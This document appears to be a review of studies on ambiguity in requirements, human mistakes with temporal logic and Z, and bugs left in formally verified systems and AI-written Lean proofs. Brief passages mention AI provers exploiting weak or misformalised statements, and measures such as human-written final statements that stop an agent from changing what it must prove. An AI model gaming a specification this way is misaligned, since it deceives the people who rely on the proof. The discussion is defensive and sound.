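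The last kind is an unnoticed disambiguation that came to light by chance. If the customer had never mentioned the staff, the analyst would have left the interview with the same wrong idea and no reason to doubt it. Such errors go straight into the requirements, and the classification leaves them out because it relies on what the analyst eventually realises.

### What reviewers heard in the recordings

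Spoletini and colleagues tested whether listening to a recording of an interview would reveal ambiguities the analyst had not pursued. They recruited 42 students, 30 of them undergraduates at Kennesaw State University in the United States and 12 master's students at the University of Technology Sydney. Half played customers and had a week to think of a mobile app they would want built for $30,000. The other half played analysts and had 30 minutes to interview a customer before writing a list of requirements.

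Two people then reviewed each of the 21 recordings. The analyst marked every point where they had asked for clarification and every point where they now wished they had. A student who had played the customer in a different interview listened independently and noted each remark that seemed to call for a question. The instructions suggested what to listen for, such as remarks with an unclear purpose or remarks that contradicted earlier ones.

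The three sets of notes contained about 16 ambiguities per interview on average. The analysts had raised 32 per cent of them during the interview, and the other 68 per cent emerged only in the reviews. Of the total, 37 per cent were noticed only by the second listener. In an earlier pilot, two experts reviewed ten student interviews and found that 46 per cent of the ambiguities had gone undetected during the interviews.

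Only about 7 per cent of the ambiguities found in the two reviews appeared in both. On average, the analysts found five new ambiguities when they listened again, and the second listener also noted about 15 per cent of those. If the second listener noticed 15 per cent of all the ambiguities, then the seven or so they found beyond those raised in the interview would imply a total of around 45, far more than the two reviewers found together. This estimate assumes that the same things are ambiguous to every listener, but what puzzles one may be clear to another. Even if the estimate is wrong, a third listener would probably have had new questions.

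Nobody went back to the customers to check whether the extra questions would have corrected a mistake or revealed a new requirement, though Spoletini and colleagues planned to study this in industry. We therefore can't conclude that analysts misunderstand two thirds of what matters. The comparison also favours the reviews. Analysts had half an hour and had to keep a conversation going, while reviewers could stop the recording whenever they liked and were told to look for ambiguities. Where reviewers recorded their time, they took about twice as long as the interview. The statistical tests add little, because they check only whether the average number of extra ambiguities was above zero, and a count cannot fall below zero.

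The students' inexperience matters too. Spoletini and colleagues cite research in which students with a good knowledge of computer science performed about as well as professionals, but acknowledge that role-playing differs from industrial work. Professional analysts might catch more during the interview, but real customers may also leave more unsaid, because a student with a new app idea has little of the tacit knowledge that a pharmacist builds up over years. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second hearing produces new questions, but it can't establish how many questions a professional would miss.

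Ambiguities noticed only during the interview made up 35 per cent of the total at Kennesaw State but 8 per cent in Sydney. Spoletini and colleagues suggest that the Kennesaw students did better because their training had paid more attention to ambiguity. If so, even a little training may help, since their preparation included just a two-hour lecture on interviewing. However, the Kennesaw students also received marks for taking part, unlike the Sydney students, and the Sydney figure comes from only six interviews.

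## Experiments with people who write and check formal specifications

Once requirements are written down, someone has to translate them into formulas and someone should check that the formulas mean the same thing. Supporters of formal methods have long said that translation exposes faults in the text, because a formal language forces people to be precise. Researchers have tested this claim, as well as how well people understand the resulting formulas.

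### What happened to 57 known defects

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages* (2001), Erik Kamsties (who also co-wrote the water tank paper), von Knethen and colleagues asked student teams to formalize a nine-page description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet. The description's 42 requirements contained 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. The researchers counted only omissions that a reader could spot without knowing the subject, such as a missing response to some input.

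Each team wrote its model in a different specification language, with software that could check or simulate the model, and worked on it for at least 100 hours. Kamsties and colleagues report 17 students in one place and 10 plus 9 in another. They also mention six teams but list seven in their results.

The Kaiserslautern teams could send questions to the document's author, who played the customer. The Munich teams had a tighter schedule and met the customer only at the end. The researchers then traced each defect to one of three outcomes. A team could have removed the defect, either after asking or silently, so that the model matched what the customer wanted. It could also have carried the defect over into the model, or turned it into an error, meaning a definite statement that was wrong.

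The table adds up the results for three teams at each site, so every defect counts three times. It leaves out a fourth Kaiserslautern team, whose model was not detailed enough to assess.

| Outcome | Ambiguities | Omissions | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaiserslautern** | **114** | **39** | **18** |
| Removed | 82 | 28 | 10 |
| – of which silently resolved | 66 | 11 | 5 |
| Carried over | 10 | 8 | 7 |
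| Turned into an error | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| **Munich** | **114** | **39** | **18** |
| Removed | 63 | 22 | 7 |
| Carried over | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Turned into an error | 42 | 5 | 1 |

These three Kaiserslautern teams reported 16 of the 39 omissions to the customer but only 18 of the 114 ambiguities. They removed 72 per cent of each. Of those they removed, they resolved most omissions by asking the customer and most ambiguities by choosing a reading themselves. The languages seem to have helped with omissions, because a model with no response to some input looks unfinished. But when a formula captures one reading of an ambiguous sentence, it looks complete, and nothing in it points to the other reading.

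The silent choices were usually right. The Kaiserslautern teams settled about 88 ambiguities without help and got 22 wrong. This fits the finding from the Dutch project and Ribeiro's study that ambiguity often does little damage. But each of these teams still produced about seven wrong statements from a nine-page description of a toy. Kamsties and colleagues expect more of the unspoken assumptions to be wrong in more complex systems.

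Some silent choices resolved ambiguities that the team had noticed. One team said it had reported only the issues it could not solve itself, so it must have noticed others. The final interviews showed that teams often had not recognised an ambiguity at all, but the published counts do not separate the two cases.

In Munich, the teams turned 42 ambiguities into errors, compared with 22 in Kaiserslautern. Access to the customer could explain most of the difference. The Kaiserslautern teams removed 16 ambiguities after asking the customer, and if they had guessed wrong on all of those, they would have made 38 errors. But the Munich teams also had less time and used different languages. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference significant and report a p-value of 0.495, apparently a misprint for 0.0495. Even the smaller value comes from an approximation. An exact two-sided test with three teams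 on each side cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

Kamsties and colleagues recommend inspecting the text for ambiguities before formalizing it and involving customers during formalization. They add that simulating the finished model is not enough, because it can reveal a misinterpretation but cannot show that there are none.

### "Exactly once" in temporal logic

People can also read a requirement correctly and write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them noticed a mistake in a talk on robot planning. The mistake was in the speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic, the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until", and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed it.

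Ninety students first wrote and answered questions, and the most revealing questions went into three further surveys. Participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states.

| Participants | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when putting formulas into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
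| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had encountered the logic before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods. The researchers answered fewer questions than the students, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

One task was to write a formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made the same mistake, which amounts to this formula:

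◇(red ∧ ○□¬red)

The symbol ○ means "in the next state". The formula requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off for ever. That describes the last time the light is on, but it allows any number of earlier times. A correct formula also keeps the light off beforehand:

¬red U (red ∧ ○□¬red)

| What the light does | Common answer | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Off, on, then off for ever | True | True |
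| On, off, on, then off for ever | True | False |
| Off for ever | False | False |

The people who made this mistake seem to have taken "eventually" to mean "the first time that". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

The common answer is sound in Lahiri's sense, because it accepts everything the sentence allows, but it is weak. Suppose an engineer used it to require that a medical pump deliver a dose exactly once. A pump that delivered five doses and then stopped would provably satisfy the formula. Every correct pump would satisfy it too, so no unexpected failure would lead the engineer to recheck the formula.

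The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". The formula □(red → ○¬red) means that whenever the light is on, it is off in the next state. Without the □, the rule applies only to the first state, so if the light is off at the start, the formula is true whatever happens later. Leaving out the □ also weakens the specification.

Other mistakes produce contradictory formulas. Two people in a later study wrote □(blue ∧ ○¬blue) for a blue light that should alternate between on and off. This formula requires the light to be on in every state and also off in the next one. An engineer would probably discover the mistake quickly, because no system can satisfy the formula. Weak formulas are therefore more likely than contradictory ones to remain in a finished project.

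About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 also confused "until" with "weak until", which allows the second event never to happen. Greenman and colleagues seem to have made a mistake with "until" too, describing □red U ¬red as impossible to satisfy. Under the standard definition, it is true whenever the light is off at the start.

Some of the errors in the table came from ambiguous questions. In the 2021 student survey, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading of the question that the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light will be on at some point or that it will change from off to on. These answers account for up to 6 of the 47 percentage points. After the researchers reworded some questions, the next survey had only one such answer.

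Greenman and others (2024) ran a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, partly at a research symposium on temporal logic in AI. The 24 respondents got 34 per cent of their formulas wrong. Each received two of the five writing tasks at random, so about ten would have seen the one asking for a light that is on exactly once, and four gave the common wrong answer. The organisers allowed only 15 minutes for the whole survey, so some respondents may have rushed. A class of British students who took the original test as homework, after a lecture on the logic, got 92 per cent of all their answers right.

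### Reasoning about specifications in Z

Checking a formula also means working out what follows from it. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot studied this in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, using Z, a notation that describes a system's state and operations with set theory and logic. Their 120 participants all knew some Z and had used it for 4.6 years on average. They were 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 computing professionals.

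One task concerned the control program of a nuclear reactor, with this rule:

cooler temperature > maximum ⇒ status is not "OK"

Participants had to say what they could conclude about the temperature if the status was not "OK". It is easy to conclude that the temperature was too high, but nothing follows, because the rule does not exclude other reasons for that status. On some versions of this type of task, up to 45 per cent of participants drew the invalid conclusion.

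Almost everyone (98 per cent) could apply such a rule forwards. Fewer (83 per cent) could reason that if the status is "OK", the temperature is not above the maximum. On the two types of task where no conclusion follows, 73 and 85 per cent of answers were right, though Vinter and colleagues are inconsistent about which type was harder. More experienced users did better.

Someone who draws the tempting conclusion is reading "⇒" (implies) as "⇔" (if and only if), which could make a weak specification look complete. The expert reviewers who labelled Lahiri's weak list specification "strong" may have made this mistake.

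In a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a project team may overlook systematic errors like this in peer review, because the reviewers are likely to make them too.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, report more favourable results. They gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students in the last third of a course on Z, without time pressure. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of the questions about symbols and 79 per cent of those about implications. They scored 83 per cent on a single implication but only 66 per cent when one implication contained another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that the students knew Z sufficiently well.

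The students did worst on incomplete operations, where 63 per cent of answers were right. One of these was an "add" operation whose conditions did not cover every situation. To answer correctly, a reader has to notice what the specification leaves undefined, as a reviewer must do to catch an omission. The defect records suggest that omissions are the most damaging kind of loss.

### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

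Each of these tasks involved a small piece of logic, but a reviewer has the harder job of deciding whether a whole specification excludes everything the stakeholders would reject. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people could readily interpret specifications in temporal logic. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

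They therefore ran an experiment with signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the usual operators. For example, ◇[0,20] p means p becomes true within 20 steps. Participants saw the map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

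An invented specification shows why this is difficult. Suppose the blue player starts at home and there are no red players:

◇[0,20] at flag ∧ ◇[0,30] at home

A plan that fetches the flag and returns home satisfies this formula, as the formula appears to require, but so does a plan that reaches the flag and stays there, which loses. The second half is true immediately because the player is already at home at step 0. The second condition has to begin when the player reaches the flag: ◇[0,20](at flag ∧ ◇[0,10] at home).

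*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that Siu also worked on. The experiment used a similar game but different questions and answer options.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | Valid; invalid because no plan can satisfy it; invalid because blue could lose | Valid; invalid |
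| Accuracy expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Half of the specifications in Siu and colleagues' experiment were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given an expected score of 50 per cent, which is higher than the average participant's score.

Participants judged specifications valid more often than invalid, even when the specifications allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review, this habit would make people miss the most important faults.

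The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been little help in deciding which approvals to trust.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. Two of the three groups had to draw routes that satisfied the specification before they answered. An answer of "valid" required three winning routes, and "invalid" required one losing route. One of these groups also had software that checked each route against the specification. Average accuracy was 67 per cent with the software, 66 per cent without it, and 62 per cent in the control group, which drew no routes. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and people who drew routes took about twice as long.

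The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up and analysed four others separately, which left about 14 in each group. The group with software had a five-point advantage, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −6 to +16 points.

The exercise also had a built-in weakness, because three winning routes do not prove that a specification is valid, although one losing route proves that it is invalid. In the group without software, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They could follow the formula but had not found a route that satisfied it and still lost. One participant used a better method and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, which resembles how an optimiser exploits a loophole in a specification.

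The evidence for a bias towards approval is mixed. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and saw a similar pattern, with people generally better at recognising when a sequence matched a formula than when it did not. But Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications.

### Plain language, examples and better notation

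To make formulas easier to understand, Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither format produced significantly better answers than the raw formulas. A reader who knows what the symbols mean still has to work out which behaviours the formula allows.

A literal translation can also be hard to follow. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe an online tutor that generates English sentences from formulas. For ◇(n → □z), it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". They admit that such sentences are confusing.

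Language models can write more natural explanations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that a model briefly explain which part of the requirement each part of its formula expresses. It also discusses ltl2timeline, which draws formulas as timelines. Both aids are meant for engineers without training in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues' results are a reason to measure how many faulty formulas readers catch with such aids, since readers may like a format that does not help them.

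Concrete examples look more promising. In Greenman's follow-up survey, the researchers at the symposium misjudged 8 per cent of the sequences they compared with a formula, but got 34 per cent of the formulas wrong when they had to write them. Stakeholders should find it easier still to say whether a particular sequence is acceptable, because that requires no formal logic.

When a learner picks the wrong formula for a sentence, Prasad and colleagues' tutor responds with an example, a sequence of states that reveals the mistake. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong, most often because of the missing "always". These figures don't measure whether the feedback reduced mistakes.

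The tutor can choose a revealing example because it has the correct formula. An engineer's software would not have it, but could generate the usual wrong versions of whatever the engineer wrote and look for a sequence that one version allows and another forbids. For the red light, the engineer might have to decide whether "on, off, on, then off for ever" should be allowed. An engineer who had written the common wrong answer would have a good chance of noticing the problem. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest letting people choose among several specifications, instead of asking them to approve one, and showing examples of the behaviour each permits. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically finding plans that only just satisfy the formula, since these may be the edge cases that people overlook.

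Changing the notation can prevent some mistakes. The students in Greenman and colleagues' second survey used a language in which "after" meant "in the next state". Some wrote it between two conditions, as in English, and the software accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The course renamed the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped. The board responsible for Alloy, a related modelling language, agreed to make Alloy reject such formulas.

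Rewriting a rule may help too. Vinter and colleagues give the example of a missile system with the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss". A reader has to reason backwards to conclude from a reported hit that the missile is at the target. The equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target" lets the reader reason forwards. A statistical model fitted to their data predicts that this change would reduce an expert's risk of missing the conclusion from 4.4 to 0.5 per cent, but they did not test the prediction on new readers.

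### How far students and games represent engineers

Kamsties and colleagues say their results cannot be generalized to professional requirements engineers, but they note that starting from a detailed requirements document is typical of safety-related work such as aerospace. The task was also fairly realistic because the teams worked for weeks with proper tools and some could question a customer. However, the toy already existed, so the students could guess what it was supposed to do more easily than engineers designing something new.

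Greenman and colleagues asked about isolated sentences, and participants did not have to use a tool that could test what their formulas meant. In practice, an unexpected result from a model checker might lead the engineer to the mistake. But the check will pass if the program and the formula contain the same error. The lower error rate among the researchers who took part and the higher accuracy of Vinter and colleagues' experienced participants suggest that training and experience help.

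The two game experiments mostly recruited people with little knowledge of formal methods. This makes the experiments a fair test of the claim that ordinary users can check a robot's specification, but they provide only weak evidence about what trained engineers can do. The games also simplified the problem by stating exactly what counted as success, whereas a real reviewer often has to work out what the stakeholders want as well as what the formula means. But real reviewers also know the subject, can consult colleagues and have more to lose from a mistake, so it is unclear whether people would do better or worse at work than in the games.

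A more direct test would give practising engineers formulas from their own field, some with planted faults, and allow them their usual tools and amount of time. Until someone runs such a test, the percentages from these experiments are poor estimates of error rates in safety-critical projects. The kinds of mistake are more likely than the percentages to apply to those projects, since both students and researchers wrote the wrong formula for "exactly once", and people with years of experience in Z still misread a simple "if".

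## Errors found in systems and theorems that had been formally proved

Experiments on small formulas do not show whether errors remain in finished work, where experts have spent months or years on a specification and a proof checker has accepted the proof. Researchers can study this by looking for faults in the finished work. If the proof checker worked correctly, any fault must come from the specification, a false assumption or code that the proof did not cover.

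### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers have to behave like a single reliable one. IronFleet and Verdi run identical copies of a program on several servers, while Chapar is a key-value store.

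The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. They read the code, specifications and documentation, identified each system's assumptions, and tried to create situations in which those assumptions failed. They ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

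| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk) | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

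(One passage in the paper mentions four bugs in tools, but it describes only three.)

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false domain assumptions. Verdi's shim, for instance, was written as if one read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when it received only part of one. One of the 11 bugs occurred in code generated from verified source. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

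The fault in the build tool is an example of the evaluation gap. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output before it reached the message about the crash, so it would accept any program, including one that asserted "false".

### A specification that allowed requests to run twice

IronFleet's specification had a bug: it did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did so. A server has to recognise repeated requests because networks sometimes deliver a packet twice, and a client that gets no reply sends its request again.

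To demonstrate the omission, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the detection of repeats by changing seven lines of the program. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet comes with a simple counter as a sample application, which shows what this could mean. Suppose the counter stands at 5, a client sends one request to add 1, and the network delivers it twice:

| Server | Counter afterwards | Passes verification |
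|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | Yes |
| With seven lines changed | 7 | Yes |

The researchers also used IronFleet's own verifier to prove that, under the specification, a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They had aimed for "linearizability", a consistency standard for distributed systems, which they understood not to require running each request exactly once. They said they had known about the omission and that an application could filter out repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect the server to do this. So two groups of specialists read the same technical term differently, and the proof was valid under either reading. The developers added a comment to the source code explaining the limit.

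Fonseca and colleagues admit that they also missed the omission at first. To make similar omissions easier to find, they built a tool that damages a program at random and reports any damaged version that still verifies. It took the tool an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another to find a change that disabled the detection of repeats. A person still has to decide whether each reported change matters.

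### How well the verified parts held up

The hardest part of these systems is the protocol that lets the servers agree despite crashes and lost messages. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocol, and each system had at least one protocol bug.

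Proof explains this by adding a kind of redundancy that unverified code lacks. A mistake in verified code can survive only if the specification or the verifier also has a flaw that happens to let that mistake through.

The comparison is loose because the unverified systems are much larger and have many users to report problems. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the total numbers of bugs. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems built with the same resources but other techniques. Fonseca and colleagues' study does not answer this objection, since a team that put the same effort into testing might also have eliminated its protocol bugs.

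A more recent search had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described what happened when a Claude agent attacked the program. The author had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. After about 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the unverified software on which every Lean program depends. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes made the reader run out of memory.

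Some of the credit belongs to Lean itself, which prevents most memory errors even in code that has no proofs. The tests also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence about whether the specification was right. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original. This is a natural requirement, but it isn't enough on its own, because a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

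### What the seL4 proofs assume

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that keeps the programs running on it apart. Its proofs connect a detailed specification to the kernel's code. The project publishes its assumptions, and seL4's website names five areas:

- **Assembly code**, which programmers wrote by hand in the processor's own instructions.
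- **Boot code**, which has to start the kernel in a correct state.
- **The machine interface**, through which the kernel controls parts of the hardware such as its caches.
- **Hardware**, which has to behave as its description says.
- **DMA**, or direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. A device that overwrote the kernel would make the proofs irrelevant.

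According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the low-level parts, which people have reviewed thoroughly by hand. The compiler used to be another possible source of faults, but an automatic tool now verifies its output for some types of processor. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, finished proving that on 64-bit ARM processors no application can learn information from the kernel without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026).

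The people who configure the system decide what counts as "authorisation". According to an older list of caveats from seL4, the security proofs also assume a correct configuration. If an engineer mistakenly lets a medical pump's display program control its motor, the kernel will enforce that permission.

Most of these assumptions concern the model gap, but the seL4 project has also checked the specification itself, by proving that the detailed specification has general security properties, such as that no program can change data without authority. A reviewer can much more easily check a short statement like that against what people want than a description of the whole kernel. Fonseca and colleagues recommend the same approach.

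### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Large proofs used to take experts years, so there were few verified systems to examine. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in the Rocq proof language, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

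The project chose one kind of property for all the libraries without asking each library's users what they wanted. It applied this property through existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input within the limits could cause the crash, instead of trying only some inputs.

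EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proved property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Assertions are checks that programmers write into their code, so the specifications did include a little of what each library's programmers intended.

The guarantees have several limits:

- They cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every way of using them.
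- Inputs must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux.
- They leave out programs with several threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and hardware that misbehaves.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, cites Anthropic's own note that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library. The source code is largely the same, so the proofs are still good evidence about it, but they don't cover the compiled program that most people use. In Leip's comparison of two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text match, the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and the one that ran on Leip's x86 machine has 316.

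Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program. The proof assumes that the processor matches a specific model, the operating system grants requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash while starting up.

Despite these limits, trying to prove the libraries safe was useful. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, an XML parser. A failed proof attempt can expose faults in a program, but only those that violate the chosen property.

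### Why "it never crashes" is easier to specify than "it works"

Memory safety means roughly that a program reads and writes only the memory it is supposed to use. Practically nobody wants a program that violates it, whether the program displays photographs or calculates wages. Someone can therefore define it once and apply it to 123 libraries without knowing what any of them is for.

Writing a functional property requires knowing what a particular program should do. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would still satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines "logic bugs" as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect, and a proof of memory safety does not rule them out unless a programmer has written an assertion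 that covers the rule.

The project with Theorem did include two functional proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, another compression program, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. In a check of more than 1.7 million random programs, the two gave the same result for 99.95 per cent. The roughly 850 programs that differed were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. In both cases somebody had already settled what the software should do, in a standard or in a program that everyone accepts as the reference, but a company that wants a new booking system has neither.

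When no reference exists, people still have to supply the intent. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read earlier messages. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents worked on the proofs without human help. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by changing what it had to prove.

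The proofs for Signal came to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read. But they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs get easier to produce. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the Signal figures support their claim.

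### Erdős problem 124: the easier of two problems

In mathematics, a theorem's statement serves as the specification. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, an AI system may prove or disprove a statement that nobody was interested in. For example, someone might write "a − b = 0" to mean that two natural numbers a and b are equal. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and the condition also holds whenever a is smaller than b. A conjecture that depends on this condition may then have a trivial counterexample, which a system that tries to settle the statement by any valid means is likely to find.

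Erdős problem 124 looks similar but is a different case. The problem, one of hundreds that Paul Erdős left open, concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved it in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone got excited. He had the impression that something was wrong with a formal version from Google DeepMind, whose Formal Conjectures repository contains open problems stated in Lean.

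Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, answered within hours. Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The harder one is in his 1996 paper with three colleagues, and the easier one is in two little-known problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, with a short argument that Bloom compared to the solution of a competition problem. The proof apparently did not help with the harder version.

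The Lean statement therefore matched something Erdős wrote. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, also considered the statement faithful to the problem on Bloom's website. The same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. If Tao is right, the loss happened when Erdős wrote the problem down, almost 30 years before anyone translated it, and even a perfect translation would have preserved it. Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem but called this pure speculation.

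Lean formalizations also contain genuine mistranslations. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on everything in Formal Conjectures and reporting the successes, the failures and the problems where the AI exposed a misformalized statement. He evidently expected some misformalized statements, but nobody in the discussion said how many there had been.

The fault in problem 124 was found in large part because people were surprised. When a system quickly solves a problem that has been open for decades, experts want to know why it was so easy. A software team, by contrast, expects its program to pass verification, so an easy success is less likely to make anyone reread the specification.

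### How mathematicians now check the statement

For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle write the formal proof but wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits", according to a passage quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This prevents Aristotle from proving an easier statement instead, but does not protect against Alexeev's own mistakes in writing it.

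Epoch AI, a research group, has built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked problems that seemed difficult and interesting, which should also reduce the risk of including another problem that was open only because nobody had tried it. Anyone can read the Lean version of each problem and look for errors in it.

Lean can also list the axioms on which a proof depends, which exposes a proof that has simply assumed what it was supposed to show. This is a check on the proof and not on the statement. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a good illustration. One package disproves a conjecture of Erdős about the largest number of pairs, ν(n), that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. The conjecture was that for some constant C,

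ν(n) ≤ n^(1 + C / log log n)

The package proves that no constant C makes the conjectured bound, with exponent 1 + C / log log n, hold, and it uses only Lean's standard axioms. A separate Lean benchmark contains a stronger statement, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. Because C / log log n tends to zero as n grows, it eventually falls below any fixed amount, so the stronger result implies the weaker one but not the reverse. Either result could be summarised as "Erdős's conjecture is false". The package's description states that its theorem is the weaker one, which readers could not have learned from the list of axioms.

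How hard a formal statement is to check depends on what it mentions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a Lean proof of that theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one: for n > 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Almost anyone can see whether that is what Fermat meant. A formal statement of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would be much harder to check. The conjecture states that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal, and in November 2025 Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main mathematical library defined neither of them. Whoever formalizes the conjecture must also define both quantities correctly, and only specialists can check those definitions.

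### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. That share depends on how many bugs the other parts contained, so it does not show how often specifications are wrong. Bugs in the shim layer were also easier to notice, because most of them made a server crash or hang, while neither specification bug visibly affected the running servers.

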